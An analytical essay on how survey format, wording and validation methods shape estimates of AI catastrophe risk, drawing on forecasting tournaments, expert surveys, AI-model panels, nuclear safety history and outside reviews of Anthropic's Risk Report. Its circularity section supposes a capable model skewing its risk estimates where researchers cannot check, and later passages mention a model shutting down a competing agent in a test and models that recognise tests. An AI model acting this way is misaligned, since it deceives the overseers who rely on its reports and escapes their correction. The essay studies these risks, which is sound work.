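The largest known effect of format on estimates of AI risk comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament. The organisers asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. They then answered in the form "1 in X".

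| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. These are too far apart for any government to treat as the same estimate. But the ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, from 40% in the first format to 50% in the second. The public's answers may contain some information about which risks are larger, even though they contain almost none about how large any of them is.

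The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which one mattered. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described a further test in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only mean that the risk is very low. But percentages also have anchors, since people mostly see them between 1% and 99%. Someone who means "almost certainly not" may write 1% or 2% without meaning that number literally.

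Nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect for both groups, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another participant replied that even a thousandfold drop in the estimates would transform the debate. The superforecasters' tournament answers are somewhat reassuring, because the percentage format did not stop them from giving answers below 1%. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

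Less reassuringly, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Some people may be more pessimistic about everything. They may also differ in how they turn "unlikely" into a number, in which case part of the disagreement about AI has little to do with AI.

### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

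AI Impacts, a research group, has run several large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) report the largest, with 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Different respondents saw different versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment."

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
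|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19% |

A disaster that follows from people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the estimate in the last row should not be higher than the one in the first. But the more specific question got the higher answer, as in Istanbul. The doubled median exaggerates the effect, because many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The means differ by only about a fifth. Wording therefore seems to have affected these researchers' answers much less than the change of format affected the public's, although nobody asked the researchers for odds.

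The same survey found a far larger gap in forecasts of AI progress. Researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents to the second question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind. They may also have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks. If a premise about timelines relies on such a survey, the choice of question can therefore move the date by 69 years.

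### A vote share reported as a probability

An early LEAP report gave rapid AI progress a 23% chance. The survey for the report asked experts what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each progress scenario was closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

In November 2025, readers pointed out two errors. Panel members will have to pick one of the three scenarios even if none fits well, so the rapid scenario could be the closest match without coming true. An expected share of votes is also different from a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

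Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of clearly rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would vote for that scenario. Otherwise, the expert expects 15% of the panel to vote for it anyway. The expected vote share is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%.

This expert would answer "about 23%" while believing that clearly rapid progress has only a 10% chance. If everyone were certain to agree in 2030 on which scenario had occurred, the two numbers would be the same.

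The institute reworded its report to describe the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. A member of the team defended the question but accepted that the description had been wrong. The correction also weakens the earlier check of whether the panel's forecasts are consistent, because that check used 23% as the weight on rapid progress. If the weight were 10%, with slow progress kept at 28%, the forecasts would still be consistent, but the implied risk of a global catastrophe by 2030 under moderate progress would almost triple, from 0.1% to about 0.29%.

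### The MIT Delphi study

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the 2025 survey that used the Delphi method to rank AI risks. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, in September, October and November. The survey was published in June 2026.

The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Experts rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide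 collapse of democracy.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. In the other, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the mean probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity, and for AI misalignment.

| | Business as usual | With pragmatic safeguards |
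|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Five of the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual remained above 10% with pragmatic safeguards. These included environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The experts considered governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for reducing the risks, and users and the public most exposed to them.

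*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that these numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Its experts have no forecasting records, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The scale also has a gap, because "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct level to choose.

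### From eighteen risks to one probability

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

But the risks overlap heavily. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, lists false information, the loss of a shared reality and large-scale disinformation as separate risks, and one campaign of AI-written propaganda could belong to all three. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were six independent dangers, each counted three times and each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If every catastrophe from the other risks also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%, the highest figure for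 any single risk. The survey had no question about this overall probability, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions against inferring a high one.

LEAP's 62% forecast for 2050, of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, answers a similar question. According to Forecasting Research Institute, the experts also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. This appears to assume that the event happens at some point before the end of 2050, as the neighbouring figure for 2035 does, so the overall chance by 2031 is about 0.62 × 0.25, or 15%. (If the one-in-four chance were unconditional, the answer would simply be 25%.)

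An event that kills 50 people is much easier to cause than one that kills a million, yet the 15% is lower than the MIT figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons taken alone. The two surveys also differ in several other ways.

| | MIT study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Or financial damage | More than $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Or intangible harm | Counts | Does not count |
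| Cause | One category of risk | An AI-driven event |
| End of period | September 2030 | 2031 |
| Assumption about safeguards | No new ones | None stated |
| Who answers | People who know that risk | The whole panel |
| Reported average | Mean | Median |

Different definitions explain part of the gap. The MIT study counts the loss of democracy as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. An expert could also add up losses over five years, so fraud costing $21 billion a year would pass the threshold without any single disaster. But LEAP's definition requires far fewer deaths, which by itself would raise LEAP's estimate relative to the MIT study's.

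The estimate also depends on which average is reported. In the survey of AI researchers, the same answers about extinction had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. If the MIT answers were skewed to the same degree, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%. The assumed scenario matters too. LEAP's experts presumably expect some safeguards, and in the MIT scenario with pragmatic safeguards, the highest figure falls to 12%, below LEAP's 15%.

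These differences could explain the whole gap between LEAP and any one of the MIT risks, but they explain less of the MIT numbers taken together. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each imply that an average of 1.8 risks will reach catastrophe by 2030. Overlap between the risks would change how often they reach catastrophe together, but not that average. Even with pragmatic safeguards, 24 risks at 5% each would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent.

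The format may have inflated the answers here. The experts answered separate questions about many component risks, the same arrangement that led Tversky and Koehler's students to a total of 127%. The five-level scale may also have raised the estimates. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people shift their probabilities towards an equal share for each category, which for five levels means 20% each. This could help explain why the experts estimated at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even from risks such as AI working less well for some groups of people. But we can't separate this effect from sincere pessimism, because every expert used the same scale.

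*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since any forecast from 1% to 100% would be consistent with an estimate of 10%. The ranking of the risks may be more reliable than the estimates themselves, but it also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, but twentieth by expected severity.

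### How well the remedies work

Karger suggests giving forecasters known risks to compare with the unknown one, and he tried this on his interviewer. She first guessed that the chance that an American's death will come from a bee or wasp sting is less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The comparison cut her error from a factor of more than 20 to a factor of 1.4. It also raised her estimate, whereas the list of examples in the extinction survey lowered people's estimates.

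Karger acknowledged that one good guess proves little. In an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events. This research can use deaths from lightning or falling fridges, where the answers are known, but it can't establish that the same comparisons help with AI, because an AI takeover is much less like a sting or a lightning strike than those are like each other. The choice of comparisons might determine the estimate people give for a takeover.

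Asking for frequencies can reduce logical errors. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second answer was higher for 65% of respondents, even though the second group is part of the first. When the question described 100 men and asked how many fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. But *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reports conflicting results for weather forecasts, including one experiment in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies.

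Frequencies are also hard to use for rare cases. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking medical specialists to picture 100 patients with oesophageal cancer and particular characteristics. The specialists found this extremely difficult or impossible because the disease is so uncommon in the Netherlands. Picturing 10,000 worlds that have built superintelligent AI is surely at least as hard.

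According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a 1-in-20 risk more worrying than a 5% risk. Someone who wants to express mild concern might therefore give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format than in percentages. This could explain the direction of the difference in the public survey, but hardly a factor of 600,000. The article also recommends presenting a risk in more than one format, and using frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but this advice is meant to help readers understand a number that someone else has already worked out.

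Forecasters could check their own estimates by answering in both formats. Someone who answers 2% and then "1 in 30 million" has made an error that would not show up in either answer alone, and can be asked which one they would bet on. LEAP's organisers say they are including tests of framing in their surveys. Either the odds format or the very rare examples shown with it could have caused the public's estimate to fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million. To separate the two, a participant in the discussion of the tournament proposed giving some people percentages with very rare examples, and others odds with common ones, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If the estimates depended mainly on the examples, the format would matter little, and a survey's choice of comparison risks would need as much scrutiny as its choice of experts.

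## Can an estimate be checked before the event?

An estimate could stay the same under every change of wording and still be wrong. The usual test is to compare an estimate with what happens. Insurers compare their flood models with flood records, and weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because everybody wants to prevent the outcomes that would test the estimate. Years without a catastrophe do little to show which estimate is right, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 2% both expect such years.

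Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that no one can show a risk model is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, but the model exists to help people avoid those outcomes. The experts at their workshop could not agree on a standard of validation that is both achievable and strict enough. The available substitutes for outcomes all test something other than the probability of catastrophe.

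### Accuracy on short-range questions

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well also share a view about extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI progress. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened, as listed in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

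| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it by more. All four results reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. If they are counted as a single event, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the experts by about three to one. If the four results were unrelated, the odds would be about 65 to 1, which is the product of the four ratios between the columns.

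On the full set of questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters made up for their AI forecasts with better ones on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. In both fields, the superforecasters had expected less change than the experts, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI.

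Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. An algorithm that predicts no change would also predict no AI catastrophe, and it would score well until one occurred.

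In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-range risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This weakens one argument for the lower estimates, which is that the participants who best predicted other people's opinions in 2022 tended to give them. That argument would be stronger if the participants who best predicted events had also given low estimates.

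However, a score based on 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which could hide a real connection between skill and worry. If skill accounted for a fifth of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between skill and worry were 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.13. With 169 participants, chance alone could easily produce a correlation that large.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Either result will test forecasts about the speed of AI progress, and a forecaster who is right about that can still be wrong about the danger.

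### Smaller harms

Forecasts of smaller disasters are closer to the subject, and people can check some of them within a few years. For example, LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at roughly 15%. If several such events occurred by then, forecasters who had thought them very unlikely would have to justify their estimates of larger ones.

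Such questions can show which of two groups forecasts better only if the groups give different answers. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters and the experts both predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. The actual number will therefore give little reason to trust one group over the other on pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity.

Estimating the chance of a global catastrophe from a count of small disasters also requires extrapolating a long way. A global catastrophe would kill around 800 million people, 16 million times as many as an event with 50 deaths. As in titotal's example of terrorism, the estimate would depend heavily on how quickly events become rarer as the death toll rises.

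Asking about several levels of severity, as the Automated AI Risk Outlook does, would help. Counts of events with 50, 500 and 5,000 deaths would show how quickly frequency falls with size, at least over that range. But larger events may have different causes. LEAP's experts expected the first such event to come from a cyberattack or from errors in critical infrastructure, which are poor models for a takeover. An AI system that sought power and understood its chances might avoid small attempts and wait until it could succeed. Counting smaller harms is therefore a better check on estimates of misuse, where criminals often try and fail, than on estimates of loss of control.

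### Testing the parts of a risk model

Engineering-style models offer more to test because they contain many numbers besides the final estimate. A modeller can start with backtesting, which means running the model on data from past years and comparing its output with the recorded harm. Jackson and colleagues report that this is difficult even for cybercrime, because sources disagree widely about the damage and rarely note whether the attackers used AI. It will get harder as AI spreads into ordinary criminal work, because there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare against. Modellers will then be able to measure how much difference AI makes only through experiments.

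AI developers and outside evaluators already run some of these experiments. In uplift studies, novices attempt a task such as a hacking challenge with or without an AI system. The workshop paper proposes comparing a risk model's estimates with the results before adding those results to the model, a procedure it calls partial validation. The comparison has to come first because once modellers have adjusted an estimate to fit a study, they can't use that study to test it.

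Suppose a model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step from 20% to 40%, and a trial gives AI to 100 novices but not to another 100. If the model is right, the measured gain will usually fall between 8 and 32 percentage points. A measured gain of zero would count heavily against the model, but the trial could not distinguish a true gain of 15 points from one of 25. It would also leave the other steps untested.

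When modellers have nothing to compare a model with, they can still test how much its result depends on each input. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary an input across its plausible range and see how far the result moves. If it barely moves, an error in that input matters little. Sensitivity analysis is less reassuring for models that multiply a chain of numbers, as Carlsmith does with the probabilities of his premises and SaferAI does in its equation. In these models, an error in any factor changes the result by the same proportion, so halving one factor halves the result.

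Another check uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it. Imagine that AI doubles the number of attacks and triples the harm from each, so that total harm rises from 1 unit to 6. The increase in attacks adds 1 unit if the modeller applies it first and 3 if the modeller applies it second. Its Shapley value is the average, 2 units, which leaves 3 units of the rise for the increase in harm per attack. The ranking would be stable if harm per attack still had the larger share when another group of experts supplied different numbers.

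A stable ranking doesn't show how high the risk is, though. Multiplying the starting level of harm by 100 would leave both shares unchanged. The check can help someone decide which part of an attack to defend against, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the risk is below 0.1% a year.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the assumption behind each input, along with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. Maintainers could then see which part of a model to revise when an assumption fails, for instance because a more capable AI system appears or investigators document a new kind of attack. They couldn't use the record to confirm that the model is right.

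### Tests for panels of AI models

SaferAI used a language model to play the experts in most of its cyberattack scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tries to determine, without knowing the true values, when such estimates deserve trust. It runs the Delphi method with five copies of a language model, each playing a different specialist, and another copy that summarises the arguments anonymously between rounds.

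They require any reliable estimator to be accurate and well calibrated on similar quantities whose values people can check, and to improve its estimates when it receives relevant evidence. Failing either test disqualifies the panel. Sound reasoning in the written explanations and agreement with human experts, who may be wrong, count only as supporting evidence.

To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time from three hacking benchmarks and had the panel estimate it from the remaining results. In most cases, this meant predicting how often a particular AI agent succeeds. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. The panels' stated uncertainty ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases across the models tested.

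The panels also responded to evidence. On two benchmarks, when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates correlated slightly negatively with the true values. With full information, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the gain came from naming the agents, so the panels probably relied on what they already knew about which AI systems are strong.

Comparisons with people gave more mixed results. In one earlier study, two panels of security experts estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to succeed in developing malware. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first expert panel by an average of 5 percentage points. But the two expert panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so the GPT-5.1 panel must have differed from the second by at least 11.6. Because the experts disagreed this much, agreement with them is a weak test of an estimate.

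A disagreement can be more informative. In a ransomware study, both AI panels gave suspiciously low figures for the size of a ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000. The panellists' written reasoning showed that most had started from the product, $165,000. That figure already includes the payment rate, so a risk model that multiplied by the rate again would have understated the loss by 70%. After the researchers clarified the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers came within 6% of the human median.

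Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050, assuming strong warming, the AI panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. When the GPT-5.1 panel received observations published after the original study, its medians fell by 11% to 28% across dates and scenarios. The panel was right to update on the evidence, but doing so moved it further from the human experts, who had not seen the new data.

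Discussion made the panels' estimates look more certain than they were. In the ransomware study, estimates from different specialists played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 after. Estimates from the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Agreement among copies of one model therefore shows little about accuracy, and anyone using these panels should compare several models.

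These results support using AI panels to estimate well-defined quantities close to known cases. The panels were least reliable when they had to extrapolate beyond those cases, as they would for an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. On one benchmark, calibration error was largest when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had seen.

### Circularity

AI models that estimate AI risk are judging systems much like themselves, which Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. Part of the concern is that models trained on similar text may share ordinary biases.

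The more serious concern is that a capable model might deliberately skew its answers. A model that preferred people to think AI is safe could answer accurately whenever researchers already knew the answer and give low estimates only where they couldn't check, such as for the probability of a takeover. It would pass the accuracy test, which uses questions with known answers. It could also pass the evidence test by starting with estimates that were too low and then moving them in the right direction.

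There is no evidence that the models in Lorenz and Fritz's study did this, but the possibility matters because the safeguard fails in exactly the scenario being estimated. Jackson and colleagues don't want to exclude AI estimates, because human experts are scarce, but they recommend combining them with human oversight and other methods. The losses that companies report will eventually reveal errors in a model's estimate of cybercrime losses, but there may be no similar way to correct an estimate of takeover risk.

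### The nuclear record

Nuclear power is a rare case in which engineers calculated the probability of a disaster early and the estimate could later be compared with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, is also the example that most inspired Jackson and colleagues. Its analysts traced accident sequences at two American reactors and estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in any year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

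In 1978, a group under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The reviewers approved of the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But they could not determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they concluded that the study's margins of error were far too narrow. The analysts had little data on many failures and had struggled with events that disable several safety systems at once. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

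About ten weeks later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Its account of how reactors fail was useful even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of the overall risk.

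The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The table applies the 1975 estimate to that record.

| | Reactor-years | Core-damage accidents predicted | Accidents that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 4,000 | About 0.2 | 1 (Three Mile Island) |
| World | About 20,000 | About 1 | 3 (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) |

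If the estimate were exactly right, there would still be an 8% chance of three or more accidents, so having three instead of one does not clearly show that it was wrong. The result also depends on whether one counts accidents or reactors. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, which brings the number of meltdowns to five. Under the same estimate, the chance of five or more would be only 0.4% if meltdowns were independent, but those at Fukushima were not. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Lewis's group had worried about this kind of common cause.

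Applying the estimate to the whole world also favours its critics, since the study covered only two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. If we count accidents rather than reactors, the record is consistent with any rate between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year. The 1975 figure is within that range, towards the optimistic end. It was probably too low by a factor of a few, but it was not off by a factor of a hundred.

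That is a respectable result for a calculation that its own reviewers could not confirm. But the engineers had advantages that AI modellers lack. They could test pumps and valves, they understood the reactor's physics well, and hundreds of similar reactors kept running after each accident. Even so, it took decades to narrow the accident rate to a range whose upper end is 14 times its lower end. AI systems change within months, and after an AI takeover, researchers could not keep counting accidents across hundreds of similar cases as they did with reactors.

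### The chance that the argument is wrong

Lewis's group found that the study's margins of error were too narrow, but could not say what the right number was. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to include such doubts. They point out that when a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, it gives that probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

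P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The reader's probability is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a flaw. The same doubts have very different effects on other estimates.

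| Estimate in the report | Reader's probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million | 10,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 11 times higher |
| 0.1% | 0.1009% | 1% higher |
| 10% | 9.991% | 0.1% lower |

The reader's estimate can't fall below 10 in a million, however small the number in the report. *Probing the Improbable* used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth, as its test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) takes up the point and argues that the upper bound on the collider's risk mostly reflects the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

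Most arguments probably have more than a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies of hospitals found dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives depended on the arithmetic. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

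Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument by assessing its background theory, its model of the case and its calculations separately. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate, so their probabilities multiply. An argument with a 99% chance of an adequate theory, a 95% chance of an adequate model given that theory and a 99.9% chance of correct calculations has a 94% chance of being sound. Reactor engineers could rely on the theory and had to worry mostly about the model, for example whether it included a large enough wave. Arguments about AI takeover have a weaker background theory, because researchers still disagree about what goals advanced AI systems will have.

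The formula is a serious problem for extremely low estimates of AI risk. David Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's premises multiply to 0.00002%, or one in five million. A reader who thinks there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, should put the probability at about one in 10,000, which is 500 times higher. The formula also applies to very high estimates, so someone who is 99% sure of a catastrophe should become less sure after allowing for mistakes.

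But the formula doesn't give the risk if the argument fails, so readers must supply their own fallback estimate. Most physicists would choose a tiny number for a collider even without the official safety report, whereas for AI this is the number in dispute. A reader with a fallback of 0.01% would raise Thorstad's figure only to about one in 830,000, while a reader with a fallback of 30% would raise it to 0.3%. The calculation shows why a very low estimate needs an exceptionally reliable argument, but it leaves people who began with different views almost as far apart as before.

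A second argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one if the two don't share the same weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The second argument adds little if both depend on the same doubtful assumption.

### Outside review

Outsiders can also assess an argument by looking for its flaws. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August 2026, assesses the company's most advanced AI systems, including one it had not released. The report breaks its case on misalignment into eight claims and grades them in words, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The company rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia (2026). In one controlled test, Claude Mythos 5 had shut down another AI agent that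 was competing with it.

One of the eight claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports at most "unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that behaved well because it recognised tests could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists such awareness among the limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which raises the problem of circularity again.

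METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the misalignment case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". On this reading, the low rating could stop being accurate as the models improve, even if nothing else changes.

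The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is not low. If reviewers would endorse a "low" rating 95% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, their endorsement should lower the reader's estimate to about 14%. If they would endorse a wrong rating only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

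That chance depends on what the reviewers can see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. An earlier review of this kind, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's argument that two previous models posed a very low risk of sabotage.

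In November, METR reviewed a different section of the August report, on the risks from AI that automates research and development. It had much greater access this time, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Such thresholds are meant to be easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe, but even with this access, METR concluded only that a crossing was plausible.

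## Do argument and new evidence bring estimates together?

If estimates of AI risk reflect evidence more than temperament, informed people's estimates should converge as they exchange arguments and as events prove some of them wrong. Researchers can test this long before any catastrophe.

The 2022 tournament was an early test, and its participants barely changed their estimates. They could win prizes for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts, yet Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* concluded that no amount of discussion could change minds on either side. Some participants blamed the format. One said that team discussion had declined over the months. Another had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted to being unprepared to explain why AI deserved more attention.

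### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Eleven of the participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%.

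The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They also estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
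| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

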